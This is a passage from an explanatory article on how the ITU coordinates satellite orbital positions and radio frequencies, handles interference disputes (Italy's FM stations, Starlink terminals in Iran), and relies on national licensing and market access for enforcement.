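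In the busiest bands, the Bureau starts with a simpler method, listing the networks within a fixed arc several degrees to either side of the proposed position. An administration with a network outside the arc can ask the Bureau to add it if the noise calculation exceeds 6%, and the newcomer can ask the Bureau to remove a network from the list. Both must make their requests within four months of publication and give technical reasons.

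### Four months to object

An administration on the list has the same four months to agree or object. If it objects, it must send details of the assignments it wants to protect, along with any suggestions for solving the problem.

If an administration ignores the request, the newcomer can ask the Bureau for help, and the Bureau then asks the administration for a decision. If no answer comes within 30 days, the Bureau sends a reminder and allows another 15 days. After that, the rules treat the administration as having promised not to complain of harmful interference from the new network and not to cause harmful interference to it. The same happens to an administration that objects but never supplies the details. An administration that the Bureau left off the list gets no reminder, and it loses its right to complain if it doesn't ask to be added in time.

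From October 2025, the ITU's spam filter diverted Armenia's emails to a quarantine folder, which deleted them after seven days. Armenia almost lost its objections to changes in two regional broadcasting plans, which have their own deadlines. In March 2026 the Board accepted the objections as having arrived on time and told the Bureau to check the folder regularly.

At the same meeting, the Board considered a request from Iran, which was then at war. Iran had emailed the Bureau on 20 March to say that it couldn't respond in time to the Bureau's publications, and asked the Bureau to record an objection on its behalf to every filing that might affect it, starting from 28 February. The Board agreed on the ground of force majeure, meaning events outside a government's control. It had granted a similar request from Ukraine, for which the Bureau was still entering objections in 2026.

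This reverses the usual rule, under which a government that stays silent for long enough loses its right to complain. It protects a country at war from losing its position by default, but puts newcomers at some disadvantage, since they may need the agreement of an administration that isn't answering letters. The Board treated the arrangement as temporary. According to ITU's summary, Iran was sending its own comments again by July, and the Board told the Bureau to consult Iran and stop the automatic objections if they were no longer necessary.

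Iran made its request less than three weeks after the date from which it wanted protection. Sending an email takes almost no effort, so the request is weak evidence of how much Iran values the system as a whole. But its officials evidently thought its filings were worth protecting, even in wartime.

### What the two sides trade

Once an administration has objected, No. 9.53 requires both sides to make "every possible mutual effort" to overcome the difficulties. They may negotiate by letter or in meetings. Operators know their own satellites best and often work out the terms themselves, but the ITU recognizes the result only when their administrations confirm it.

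There are several ways to reduce interference, and each has a price for the operator that accepts it.

| Change | Effect on the neighbour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower power | Less interference throughout the area served | Customers need larger dishes or get lower data rates |
| Smaller beam coverage | Less interference outside the new beam | Lost customers at the edges |
| Separate sub-bands | No shared frequencies to dispute | Less bandwidth |
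| Opposite polarisation | The neighbour's dishes reject much of the signal | Possible redesign of the satellite |
| Wider orbital separation | The neighbour's dishes pick up less of the signal | A fresh publication, and perhaps new neighbours |

Polarisation is the direction in which a radio wave vibrates. An antenna set for one direction picks up little of a wave that vibrates at right angles to it, so two satellites can use the same frequency with less interference.

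This was the first remedy that Britain and China chose in Beijing in June 1993. Britain was acting for AsiaSat, a Hong Kong operator that planned to launch a satellite to 100.5° East. China had a network, DFH-3, at 103° East. The *Summary Record of Coordination Meeting* (1993) refers to six earlier meetings. Calculations from both sides showed that most channels on shared frequencies would exceed the interference limits that the two countries had already agreed. They settled on several steps that left both orbital positions and coverage areas unchanged.

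First, one side would switch to the opposite polarisation. According to the record, this would cut interference by 4–5 decibels, or 60–68%. The British thought the reduction could reach 10 decibels, or 90%, and promised more information. Before using the channels, each side would give the other a detailed plan of the traffic in them, and they would rearrange the traffic if interference still exceeded the limits. If that failed, the side that had *not* changed its polarisation would lower its power, shift its frequencies or take other practical measures, and if necessary both sides would. As a last resort, both would tolerate more interference than their original limits allowed, which the ITU calls accepted interference.

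The order of these steps divides the burden, because the side that avoids the first concession is expected to make the second. It also let the two governments reach an agreement before they knew how bad the interference would be. They may also have been accommodating because China would soon be responsible for the satellites it was bargaining over. The British delegation pointed out that China would take over AsiaSat's filings after Hong Kong's return in 1997.

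Administrations also often negotiate over dish size, because large dishes are better at rejecting a neighbouring satellite's signal. In 2003 Thailand and China reached an agreement over filings at 120° and 122° East, where a Thai broadband satellite, iPSTAR, would be close to one of AsiaSat's positions. AsiaSat's chief executive told Via Satellite (2003) that its customers could use 60-centimetre dishes for receiving television and 80-centimetre dishes for two-way links. A guarantee that viewers can use a small dish is much easier to sell to a broadcaster than a vague promise to avoid interference.

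After administrations reach an agreement, they tell the Bureau about any changes to their published networks, and the Bureau publishes those changes. A change that suits two neighbours may create a problem for a third, which can lead to another round of coordination.

### If the talks fail

If the Bureau's advice doesn't settle the dispute, the newcomer must wait until six months after publication to notify its assignments. If the Bureau then expects harmful interference and returns the notice, the newcomer can still insist on an entry under No. 11.41, but No. 11.42 requires it to end any such interference immediately.

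If the newcomer doesn't end the interference, the Bureau reports the case to the Board, which can cancel the newcomer's entry. If the two sides later agree, the Bureau removes the remark about the failed coordination, so the newcomer can launch first and keep negotiating.

An administration has six months to insist on an entry after the Bureau returns its notice. The United States missed this deadline for a safety service that Iridium's satellites provide to aircraft. The Bureau returned the notice in August 2019 and has no record of a reply to its reminder. Iridium kept providing the service without an entry, and American officials discovered only in 2023 that some of the correspondence had gone missing. They still wanted the entry because the UN's civil aviation agency and others tend to require one before recognising a provider of safety services. In March 2026 the Board asked the Bureau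 for a complete analysis of the case.

How much each side will concede depends on what it can expect without an agreement. Suppose that A's existing network earns 100 and that B's new one would also earn 100 if A did not obstruct it. If B operates without an agreement, it has a 40% risk of having to shut down and earn nothing, so it can expect 60. A can expect 90, because it expects to lose 10, partly from interference before B stops and partly from the cost of proving where the interference comes from.

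Now B offers to lower its power. B loses 15 by doing this and A's loss falls to 2, so B gets 85 and A gets 98. Both are better off than without a deal. B would give up as much as 40 to remove the risk of a shutdown, which is why A's earlier date is valuable. But A can't simply refuse, because B would then launch anyway and leave A with 90.

A's position is weaker if it has filed for a satellite but not launched it. B can't cause harmful interference to a network that isn't operating, so it has little to fear from No. 11.42 for now. If the risk of a shutdown is only 5%, B expects 95 without an agreement and will concede no more than 5. If B is a newcomer with a large loan to repay, it may concede more, because its bank will worry about what happens if A does launch.

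Even if operator A already has a working satellite, it has good reason to reach an agreement with operator B. No. 11.42 of the Radio Regulations protects A only against *harmful* interference. B could raise A's noise by 19% and reduce its capacity somewhat without seriously degrading the service, and A would have no right to make B stop. An agreement can set a much stricter limit, in figures that both sides' engineers can check.

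### Must the earlier filer give way?

In their commentary on No. 9.6, the provision that requires coordination, the Rules of Procedure describe coordination as a "two way process", an understanding that a conference wrote into the Radio Regulations in 1988. The purpose of identifying affected administrations is to show whom the newcomer must approach, not to set an order of priority for an orbital position. An administration also doesn't obtain "any particular priority" by being the first to start coordination. Together with No. 9.53, the rule means that the earlier filer has to take part in the search for a solution, which amounts to much the same thing as a requirement of good faith, though the rule doesn't use those words.

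Jakhu takes a harder view, writing that a state that registered first has no legal obligation to accommodate a latecomer's system. The two positions are close, because the earlier filer must make an effort, but no rule sets how much it must concede, and it can keep its network unchanged if the effort fails. Its earlier filing date then matters, because No. 11.42 requires the later network to stop interfering.

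Under the rule on No. 9.6, the first country to file can't simply claim that the position is taken and refuse to discuss the matter. A country that won't supply data eventually loses its right to complain. But a determined government can still answer every letter, attend every meeting and concede nothing. A newcomer's best response is No. 11.41, which limits how much anyone can gain by stalling.

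Administrations also have a practical reason to be reasonable. An operator with several satellites is the earlier filer at one orbital position and the newcomer at another, often in negotiations with the same governments. Britain and China had met six times before their 1993 meeting, and a side that refused every request in one case could expect the same treatment in the next. This risk restrains large operators more than a country with a single satellite.

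### Three quarrels

On 21 July 1994 a Chinese rocket launched APSTAR-1, a satellite owned by the Hong Kong company APT Satellite. It was bound for 131° East, between a satellite used by the Japanese telephone company NTT and one used by Rimsat, an American company. Rimsat argued that APSTAR-1 would interfere with its transmissions. According to Tech Monitor, China agreed to move the satellite to 138° East. That position was in Tonga's name, and Tonga also let Rimsat use several of its other positions.

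APSTAR-1 was already in space, so its owner had far more to lose than a company still planning a satellite, but this did not secure its position. It is unclear how much the rules influenced the decision to move it. Satellites that close together can interfere with each other, so APSTAR-1's own customers might have suffered if it had stayed. China could have moved it to follow the rules, to avoid interference, or for both reasons.

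Thailand and China disagreed over whether a filing was still valid. China had moved satellites near the end of their lives to new positions to bring its filed frequencies into use. Thailand maintained that the satellites had never gone into use there and lacked some of the frequencies China wanted to protect. According to Via Satellite (2004), China replied that operators routinely relocate satellites and accused Thailand of merely seeking a better position in the coordination talks. China may well have been right about the motive, but that didn't make Thailand's objection wrong. If a rival's filing lapses, the next filer in the queue no longer has to negotiate with that rival, so challenging the filing is an obvious bargaining tactic. The current 90-day rule leaves less room for this argument.

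The dispute at 28.5° East was between two companies, Eutelsat of France and SES of Luxembourg. Eutelsat had been using part of the spectrum there under an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, which relied on a German filing. SES then acquired the right to use that filing from October 2013 onward. Eutelsat claimed that it had its own rights and began arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in 2012. The ITU's arbitration procedure is for member states, and Jakhu wrote in about 2010 that nobody had ever used it.

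The companies settled in January 2014. SES kept the use of the disputed frequencies, and Eutelsat received long-term capacity on SES's satellites at that position so it could keep serving customers there. They also agreed on technical terms for their networks at 28.5° East and neighbouring positions.

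## What the ITU can do when a state does not comply

Eutelsat and SES could settle because each had something the other wanted. When a foreign transmitter interferes with a radio station, the government of the affected listeners may have nothing to offer in return, and the government responsible may be in no hurry to act. The ITU's treaties set out formal steps for such cases, but most of them end in another request to the government that ignored the previous one.

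### From a complaint to the Board

Under Article 15 of the Radio Regulations, governments must settle interference with "the utmost goodwill and mutual assistance". The affected administration starts by writing to the one responsible for the transmitter, if possible on the form in Appendix 10. The form has fields for the frequency, the dates and times, the strength and nature of the interference, and the direction it seems to come from. The other administration's engineers can compare these details with their stations' schedules.

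The administration that receives the report must acknowledge it as soon as possible, but under No. 15.35 doing so does not mean accepting responsibility. A government that doesn't reply breaks the rule but faces no penalty. By July 2026, for example, Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports of interference with satellite navigation and mobile networks.

If letters don't work, the injured administration can send the whole file to the Bureau and ask for help. When nobody knows where a shortwave signal is coming from, the Bureau asks monitoring stations in several countries to take bearings on it, and the transmitter should be near the point where the bearings cross. The Bureau then contacts the government responsible and can prepare a report for the Board, with draft recommendations. This is most useful when that government doesn't know about the interference or doubts that its own station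 is the cause, and much less useful when it already knows.

The Board reviews disputed findings by the Bureau and considers interference cases. Under Article 14 of the Radio Regulations, an administration that disputes a finding can ask for a review and then take the matter to the Board. The Board's decision binds the Bureau, although the administration can still raise the case at a World Radiocommunication Conference. If the dispute is about an entry in the Master Register, the Board can have the Bureau change the entry. In an interference case, the Board can only make recommendations because it does not control the transmitter.

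The Board can also make its conclusions public. In Bucharest in 2022, the Plenipotentiary Conference, the meeting of all ITU members held every four years, adopted a version of Resolution 119 that provides for a web page where the Bureau publishes the Board's conclusions on particular cases. The Board used this provision in July 2026, after repeating that it had no power to suspend the frequency assignments of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, over unauthorised terminals in Iran. Publication may embarrass a government that wants a reputation for keeping its treaties, and it gives injured neighbours a conclusion to cite, but it is unlikely to change the behaviour of a government whose policy is deliberate and popular at home.

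### Arbitration

Article 56 of the ITU Constitution covers disputes over the meaning or application of the treaties. Members can negotiate, use diplomatic channels, follow a procedure set by another treaty between them or choose any other method they both accept. If they adopt none of these, either side may turn to arbitration. Under Article 41 of the ITU Convention, which supplements the Constitution, each side normally appoints an arbitrator and those two choose a third. The three arbitrators' decision is final and binding.

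A government that fears losing can avoid arbitration by not appointing its arbitrator. Under an optional protocol, if one side has not appointed an arbitrator within three months, the ITU's Secretary-General does so at the other side's request. But the protocol applies only between states that have joined it, and most members have not.

Jakhu found that nobody had ever used the ITU's arbitration procedure, and states have several reasons to avoid it. Arbitration can take years, while a broadcaster wants its signal back within weeks. The ITU also can't enforce an award, and the losing government would be one that had already ignored the Board. A state may also worry that a ruling in its favour will later be cited against it when it is the one causing interference.

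### Losing an entry

Deletion from the Master Register is the only penalty the ITU can carry out by itself. Under No. 13.6, the Bureau can question a recorded assignment when reliable information suggests that the station never went into use, has stopped operating, or operates differently from how its administration described it. The administration has three months to reply. If it doesn't, the Bureau sends two reminders and waits a month after each. After five months without a reply, the Bureau can ask the Board to approve the deletion. If the administration replies but disagrees with the Bureau, the Board decides the case.

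China lost the entries for its BLMIT-1 satellite network this way in July 2026. According to the ITU's summary of the Board's meeting, the Bureau had asked China to show that the network was still operating and to identify the satellite it was using. China did not answer the letter or two reminders, so the Board told the Bureau to delete the entries.

Deletion removes a network's international recognition and its filing date, but doesn't switch the satellite off. An administration that still wanted the frequencies would have to file again, behind everyone who had filed in the meantime. That would be a severe loss for an operator with customers, but it hardly matters to one whose satellite is dead. China's silence suggests that BLMIT-1 no longer mattered much to it. The deletion still helped newcomers, who won't have to avoid interfering with a network that may not exist.

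Causing interference is not enough for a station's entry to be deleted under No. 13.6. If the station transmits exactly as its administration notified, and the administration answers the Bureau's letters, the entry cannot be deleted under that rule, however many complaints there are. The Board can, however, cancel an entry that a government insisted on after coordination failed, if the interference continues. Deletion, the ITU's strongest penalty, therefore falls mainly on states that stop using a frequency or stop answering the Bureau.

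Missed deadlines carry the same penalty. At its July 2026 meeting, the Board considered five requests for more time to launch satellites and granted none.

| Country | Network | Deadline | Extension sought to | Decision in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AUSSAT-H-160E | May 2027 and January 2028, depending on the band | May 2029 | Refused |
| Thailand | THAICOM-IP1 and THAICOM-P3 | September 2026 | September 2027 | More evidence needed |
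| Oman | OMANSAT-73.5E | December 2025 | April 2027 | More evidence needed |
| Italy | SICRAL-2A and SICRAL-3A | September 2027 | March 2028 | More evidence needed |
| Liechtenstein | 3ECOM-1 (a constellation) | June 2026 | June 2027 | More evidence needed |

In response to Australia's request, the Board ruled that the Optus satellite's delay was not force majeure, because the operator had knowingly accepted a high risk by choosing a complex design on a new platform. Thailand said that its satellite was about 90% complete when a fault was found in another satellite of the same design. The Board still wanted documents from the launch company, but kept Thailand's entries in the Master Register until the end of its next meeting. Governments must value these entries highly if they are willing to describe their contracts, component failures and launch plans to the Board's twelve part-time members,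 who are officials from other countries.

The Board can be strict about deadlines because a state that misses one loses its claim unless the Board acts. But in an interference case, doing nothing favours the station causing the interference.

### Italy's FM stations

The interference from Italian FM radio to neighbouring countries has its origins in 1976, when Italy's Constitutional Court allowed private companies to broadcast locally. Large numbers of stations went on the air before the state had a system for licensing them. In 1984 governments agreed in Geneva on an FM broadcasting plan, GE84, which listed the frequencies that stations in each country could use. But a 1990 Italian law let existing private stations keep broadcasting while the state tried to reorganise the FM band.

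Italy's neighbours are still complaining. In March 2026 France, Slovenia, Malta and Switzerland were among the countries that sent the Board reports or updates. According to the ITU's minutes, most of the affected countries saw a lack of progress. France said that interference to its station at Bonifacio, in Corsica, was continuing and that another Corsican broadcaster had complained. But it also said that the two countries had met several times and approved a method for working out which stations were compatible.

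By then the Board had bypassed Italy's radio officials and instructed the Bureau's director to write to the Italian foreign ministry, which may care more about relations with Slovenia than a broadcasting department does. The letter asked the ministry to end the harmful interference and close stations that had not been through coordination. The ministry replied, but the interference did not stop.

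In July the Board found that the old cases remained unresolved and that new ones had appeared. It declared itself deeply disappointed by Italy's glaring lack of progress, which is strong language for a body that usually notes and invites. It asked Italy to do the following:

- make every effort to eliminate the harmful interference to its neighbours' FM stations;
- explain how and when it would deal with the interference and bring its FM stations within the rules;
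- shut down FM and digital radio stations that had not been through coordination, and stop licensing more of them;
- resume talks with individual neighbours;
- help to complete an agreement on digital radio among the countries around the Adriatic and Ionian seas, which could relieve the crowded FM band.

Italy, in turn, complained of several differences between its neighbours' stations and the 1984 plan. It wanted a more balanced division of frequencies, with room for a reasonable number of extra Italian stations. It also said that its uncoordinated digital stations were temporary and that nobody had reported interference from them. The Board asked the neighbours to bring their stations into line with the plan or amend the plan. But it rejected Italy's larger argument, saying that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to apply GE84, not from any lack of cooperation by its neighbours.

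Italy's request for a fairer share may have merit, since a plan made in 1984 may not suit audiences in 2026. But that is a reason to renegotiate the plan rather than exceed it, and Italy's neighbours have little reason to give up frequencies to a country already using more than it agreed to.

The interference probably lasts because closing a station would hurt its Italian owner and audience, while the benefit would go to listeners in Slovenia or Corsica, who can't vote in Italian elections. Complaints can also stop without any change in Italy. Switzerland turned off FM transmitters when it moved to digital radio, then lost so many listeners that it now plans to restore FM in 2027. The Board expects this could revive old cases of interference.

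Unlike the ITU, the European Commission can seek fines against a member that doesn't comply. If it believes an EU member is breaking EU law, it can open an infringement procedure and, if the dispute continues, take the member to the EU's Court of Justice. A country that loses and still doesn't comply can face heavy fines. In March Italy described the steps it had taken to avoid such a procedure, and by July the Board was referring to one that the Commission had already opened.

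The threat has at least led Italy to send the Commission its method for dealing with FM interference. Italy gave the Board only general aims and principles, and in July the Board had to ask again for the method and its timetable. This suggests that Italy paid more attention to the body that could eventually cost it money.

So far, though, the procedure has also hindered coordination. France told the Board that Italy had temporarily suspended their talks on FM coordination because of it. The Board replied that the Commission's action did not release Italy from its duties under the ITU's treaties. The procedure can also do little directly for Switzerland, which isn't an EU member.

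At the same July meeting, Italy asked the Board for six more months for its two SICRAL satellite networks. It blamed the destruction of a circuit-board factory, the war in Ukraine and the worldwide chip shortage. The Board asked for proof of how far construction and launch plans had progressed before each of these events, and the reasons it gave did not mention FM radio.

The Board could put much more pressure on Italy if it could make one decision depend on the other. But then every entry in the Master Register would be open to bargaining over unrelated disputes, and governments might trust the Bureau less with their filings. So the decisions should probably stay separate, even though this lets a state keep interfering with its neighbours' radio stations while asking for help with its satellites.

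### The BBC on 15 295 kHz

A British complaint about shortwave radio ended more quietly. In March 2026 the Board had a report from Britain of harmful interference to its shortwave broadcasts, and the results of monitoring that China had carried out in response. One of the frequencies was 15 295 kHz, which the BBC uses.

On 26 March, during the Board's meeting, Britain began monitoring that frequency daily. By July it had detected no interference. China also monitored the frequency and gave the Board detailed results, reporting that it had heard only the BBC's broadcast in English. The Board noted with satisfaction that there had been no harmful interference during the period and thanked both governments for their cooperation.

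The two sets of measurements agree, which is good evidence that the frequency was clear in those months, but they don't show what had been there before or why it stopped. The Board did not say who was responsible. A station may have stopped because of the complaint, or the interference may have ended when shortwave schedules changed at the end of March. If a government did order a station off the frequency, the procedure let it do so without admitting anything, which would have made compliance easier.

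Complaints can also end before the Board discusses them. France had asked the Board to consider interference to a satellite at 70.5° East, but wrote on 20 March, three days before the meeting opened, that the interference had stopped.

These cases were easier to resolve than the Italian one, partly because a shortwave broadcaster can often move easily when the season changes, whereas an FM station that gives up its frequency in a crowded band may have no other frequency to use. The ITU's procedure seems to work best where stopping is easy. Monitoring and an official letter may then be enough to persuade a broadcaster to stop, but they add little penalty for continuing.

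### Doha and the limits of the Board's mandate

Member states had a chance to give the ITU stronger powers at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists priorities ranging from submarine cables to children's safety online, none of which concerns the Board or dispute settlement. The main news for radio was a resolution, reported in *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions* (Jewett, 2026), that strengthens the ITU's role in communications around the Moon.

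There is no public sign that the Doha conference changed the Board's powers, but only authorised ITU users can read the provisional Final Acts, which could contain a revision of Resolution 119. A change to arbitration under Article 56 would take longer, because an amendment to the Constitution binds only the members that ratify it.

Only a conference of member states can enlarge the Board's powers, so the Board could not have done so itself at its 103rd meeting, scheduled for 26–30 October 2026, where it was due to return to the Italian case. In July the Board had read its mandate narrowly. It declined to consider Iran's complaints about a television channel's content and about war damage to telecommunications networks. It also said that, until a conference adopted criteria, it could give developing countries extra time for their satellites only in cases of force majeure or a delay caused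 by another satellite on the same rocket.

The 2027 conference in Shanghai could amend No. 13.6 so that states lose entries in the Master Register if they persistently cause harmful interference. Any government that voted for this change would put its own entries at risk.

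## National licensing and market access as the means of enforcement

The Board can only press governments, but companies run most of the world's transmitters. The treaty applies to those companies through Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, which forbids private persons and enterprises to operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government to which the station is subject (No. 18.1). That government can write the treaty's limits on frequency, power and location into the licence, so an operator that exceeds them breaks its own country's law.

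A licence need not name every device. For example, regulators usually license a mobile network as a whole, so its customers don't have to apply for permission to own a phone.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues radio licences for all stations except the federal government's own. It can fine an operator, revoke its licence or have its equipment seized through the courts. A 2020 law raised the maximum fine for pirate broadcasting to $2 million. In Britain, a person who transmits without a licence can go to prison for up to two years and lose the equipment.

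In December 2017 the FCC refused the Californian company Swarm Technologies permission for four satellites because they were so small that radar might not be able to track them. Swarm launched them from India the following month anyway. The FCC couldn't bring the satellites back and had no authority over the Indian rocket, but it withdrew its approval for Swarm's next launch, and in December 2018 the company agreed to pay $900,000. The FCC granted it a commercial licence in 2019. Even if Swarm could have treated the payment as a business expense, it needed the licence to run an American satellite company.

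### Permission to serve a country

A satellite operator also needs permission, called market access, in the other countries where it has customers. A government can't license a foreign satellite on behalf of the state responsible for it, but it can decide whether dishes on its own territory may communicate with that satellite.

Governments had used the same kind of pressure on the pirate radio ships of the 1960s, which broadcast pop music to Europe from international waters. The ships were hard to board legally, but they depended on advertisers and suppliers on shore. A 1965 European agreement committed governments to punish people who helped the ships, and Britain passed its own law in 1967. Radio London closed the day before that law took effect, but Radio Caroline carried on.

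The FCC sets its conditions for foreign satellites in Part 25 of its rules, which it proposed in October 2025 to replace with a new Part 100. Under Part 25, the FCC can consider a foreign satellite alongside American ones if it is already operating, has a licence from another government, or has a coordination request at the ITU. The operator must supply much the same technical information as an American applicant, including its plan for limiting space debris. An operator building a constellation must also post a bond that rises to $5 million, which it forfeits if it gives up or falls too far behind schedule. When a constellation falls behind, the ITU can do no more than reduce its recorded assignments.

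An operator may be able to enter the American market before it completes the ITU's coordination procedures. Under Part 25, however, it has no guarantee of protection from interference by other countries' stations until then. Its investors therefore know that it may have to change its frequencies or power later.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, pays more attention to how constellations will work together in practice. Since 2021 it has checked whether a new low-orbit system can coexist with those it has already licensed, and whether the new licence could restrict competition. It publishes each application so that rivals can comment. Licence conditions require operators to cooperate, and Ofcom can intervene if one system degrades another's service and the operators fail to resolve the problem.

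Ofcom also sends British operators' filings to the ITU, and it can cancel a filing if the operator doesn't meet Ofcom's conditions. A national regulator can therefore punish misconduct by taking away an operator's place in the queue, whereas the ITU's Radio Regulations Board can generally take it away only for a missed deadline, a disused frequency or a failed coordination.

The threat of exclusion works better when a company has more to lose. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million a year in a country, and obeying one of the country's rules would cost it $1 million a year. The company should obey if refusing would raise its risk of exclusion by more than ten percentage points. If it has no prospect of a licence there, the threat won't make it pay even a small cost, unless other countries would respond too.

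### Equal shares in place of the earlier date

Market access usually supports the ITU's procedures, but a regulator can also use it to replace them, as the FCC did with low-orbit constellations. In April 2016 OneWeb, which planned to provide internet access from hundreds of satellites, asked to serve the United States under a British filing. The FCC gave competitors until 15 November to apply for the same frequencies and considered all the applications together, in what it calls a processing round, rather than giving OneWeb priority for applying first. SpaceX, the company behind Starlink, applied on the last day.

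In 2017 the FCC decided how satellite constellations from the same round would share spectrum. Their operators must first try to coordinate in good faith. If they can't agree, they must split the band equally whenever two satellites line up so that one system would raise the other's noise temperature by more than 6%, the threshold the ITU uses to decide who must coordinate. At other times, each system can use the whole band.

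With a band of 500 MHz, two systems would get 250 MHz each while they were lined up. If this happened 5% of the time, each would lose an average of 2.5% of the bandwidth available to it. With n systems all lined up for a fraction f of the time, the average loss would be

f × (1 − 1/n)

Five systems lined up 5% of the time would therefore lose 4% each. Losses would be much greater in a crowded sky, where systems would line up more often.

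Dates still matter a little under this rule, because the operator that first launched a working satellite chooses its half of the band first. That choice is the earlier operator's only advantage, whereas ITU rules may require the later operator to stop interfering altogether.

The FCC's approach also gives an operator with an early ITU filing date more reason to compromise, because it can expect only an equal share in the American market if negotiations fail. Telesat, a Canadian operator with an early filing, argued that the FCC should follow the ITU's dates, but the FCC declined.

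Equal shares are good for competition among companies that apply at about the same time, but if every newcomer were entitled to one, nobody could predict how much spectrum a constellation would have in ten years. In 2023 the FCC brought back a form of date priority, based on its own dates. It limited the default equal split to systems approved in the same round. Systems approved in a later round must protect the earlier ones, but this protection expires ten years after the first approval in the later round.

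None of this breaks the Radio Regulations, which leave market access to each country. Two constellations may have equal rights to a band over the United States but unequal rights elsewhere, where operators still have to deal with priority based on ITU filing dates.

### Europe, the United States and reciprocity

A regulator that can exclude satellites for causing interference can also exclude them for other reasons, such as protecting local companies or avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the United States and Europe, partly over Europe's reservation of satellite spectrum. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, complained that foreign countries had begun to treat American satellite companies differently from their own. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC planned to vote in December on a proposal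 to place the same types of restriction on foreign operators that their home countries place on American ones. *FCC Considers Reciprocal Restrictions on Foreign Satellite Operators Amid US-Europe Tensions* (Faleti, 2026) links the proposal to disagreements with Europe over spectrum and licensing.

A valuable band around 2 GHz is about to become available in Europe. In 2009 the European Union gave two operators the right to use it for mobile satellite services for 18 years, and those rights expire in May 2027. Satellite companies want such frequencies to connect directly to ordinary phones. If a government reserves a band like this for domestic or European operators, an American company could complete its ITU coordination and still have no customers there.

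The FCC already applies a reciprocity test to some foreign satellite operators. Since 1997 it has generally presumed that satellites from members of the World Trade Organization should be allowed to compete in the United States for the services covered by American trade commitments, while operators from other countries have had to show that American satellites have effective access to their home markets. The new proposal would extend a similar test to close trading partners.

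The threat is credible because European operators have a lot to lose. SES, the Luxembourg company in the earlier dispute at 28.5° East, bought Intelsat in 2025 and has many American customers. But the December vote would only ask for comments on the proposal, and any restrictions would require a further decision. European governments may also care more about having their own satellites than about SES's American revenue, especially if they want those satellites for defence.

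Europe has a reasonable security interest in not depending entirely on one foreign company, and the United States has a reasonable complaint if the rules differ by nationality. Retaliation may persuade both sides to keep their markets open, as it can with tariffs. But it also weakens operators' incentive to follow the ITU's radio rules. Market access encourages compliance only if complying improves an operator's chances of getting in, and an operator that expects its nationality to decide the matter has less reason to spend months coordinating.

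### Starlink in Iran

Iran's complaint about Starlink shows what happens when an operator can reach customers in a country without its permission. Iran has banned the service and says it has never received an application for a licence. People have smuggled terminals into the country and used them with subscriptions registered to addresses abroad. Under No. 18.1 each terminal needs Iran's authorisation, because it transmits from Iranian territory. According to the ITU Bureau's web page on the case, *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, Iran wants the terminals disabled and is not complaining of harmful interference.

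Norway filed the main satellite networks that Starlink uses, although Starlink's owner is American. Under the ITU's Resolution 22 of 2019, the government that filed the network, here Norway, must "to the extent practicable" limit ground terminals to those that the local government, here Iran, has authorised. If unauthorised terminals appear, the local government must do what it can to stop them, and the filing government must cooperate as far as possible to resolve the matter.

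The Board first considered the case in March 2023 and asked Iran for details. Iran then ran a test showing that a Starlink terminal there could connect to an internet exchange abroad. Norway had not replied to the Bureau's letter when the Board met again that summer. By October the Board had enough information to ask both Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately. De Selding describes the Board as unimpressed by the answers from the two countries' regulators in *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*.

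The Board returned to the case at every meeting that followed.

| Meeting | What the Board found or asked for |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Again urged Norway and the United States to disable the terminals |
| June 2024 | Noted that Starlink had disabled only the terminals that Iran had reported |
| November 2024 | Asked why Starlink could cut off terminals in other countries but not in Iran |
| March 2025 | Found evidence of unauthorised transmissions and asked for a draft web page on the case |
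| July 2025 | Read Resolution 22 as implying a duty to use any available means |
| November 2025 | Told the Bureau to publish the web page |
| March 2026 | Found Norway in breach, but concluded that it could not suspend the frequency assignments |

Norway and the United States said that their licences and Starlink's contracts limited terminals to countries that had authorised them, and that Starlink had closed the accounts Iran identified. They also said that an operator could not practicably check the location of every terminal in the world. In early 2025 they said that Iran had provided no evidence of unauthorised terminals in operation.

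The practical argument was weak. Starlink had been showing users in Iran a warning in English and Persian, which the Board took as a sign that the system was checking their location. Starlink had also cut off service by location in other countries. In 2025 it disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area, a figure that matches SpaceX's announcement about suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The Board accepted that Starlink had no general duty to track terminals licensed elsewhere or to remove Iran from its coverage area, but held that the duty to act began once Iran reported unauthorised transmissions and that Iran didn't have to find every terminal first.

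The legal argument was stronger. By November 2025 Norway was unwilling to make Starlink carry out the Board's decisions unless the rules explicitly required it. It said it was not the Board's role to interpret what the 2019 conference had intended. In March 2026 the United States told the Board that it was exceeding its mandate. These objections had some basis, because the Board itself had described the duty to use any available means as implied rather than explicit. Still, a promise to cooperate as far as possible would mean little if an operator that could switch off the terminals were free not to. On the text alone, the Board seems to have the better argument about cooperation, but Norway has a fair point about who should settle an ambiguity in a treaty.

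The Board addressed its early requests to the United States as an "associated administration", a government named in Norway's filing, but in November 2025 it concluded that such administrations have no obligations under the Radio Regulations. Four months later it noted that the United States had also filed and brought into use networks that support Starlink, which gave the Board a firmer reason to ask for American cooperation.

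The Board also repeatedly asked Iran what it had done to find the terminals, and received few details. Iran said the terminals were small and portable and its territory was too large and rugged to search completely. But a fuller answer would probably not have changed the American or Norwegian position.

The dispute is about politics as well as geolocation. Iran shuts down or filters the internet during unrest, and Starlink can help people get around the restrictions. In September 2022, during protests in Iran, the US Treasury relaxed its sanctions to let companies provide more internet services to Iranians. A government with that policy has little wish to cut off the terminals. Someone who values access to information may reasonably want Norway to refuse, even if the refusal breaks the rules. But No. 18.1 makes no exception for governments that censor the internet, and setting it aside even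 for a good reason makes it harder to object when other states do so without one.

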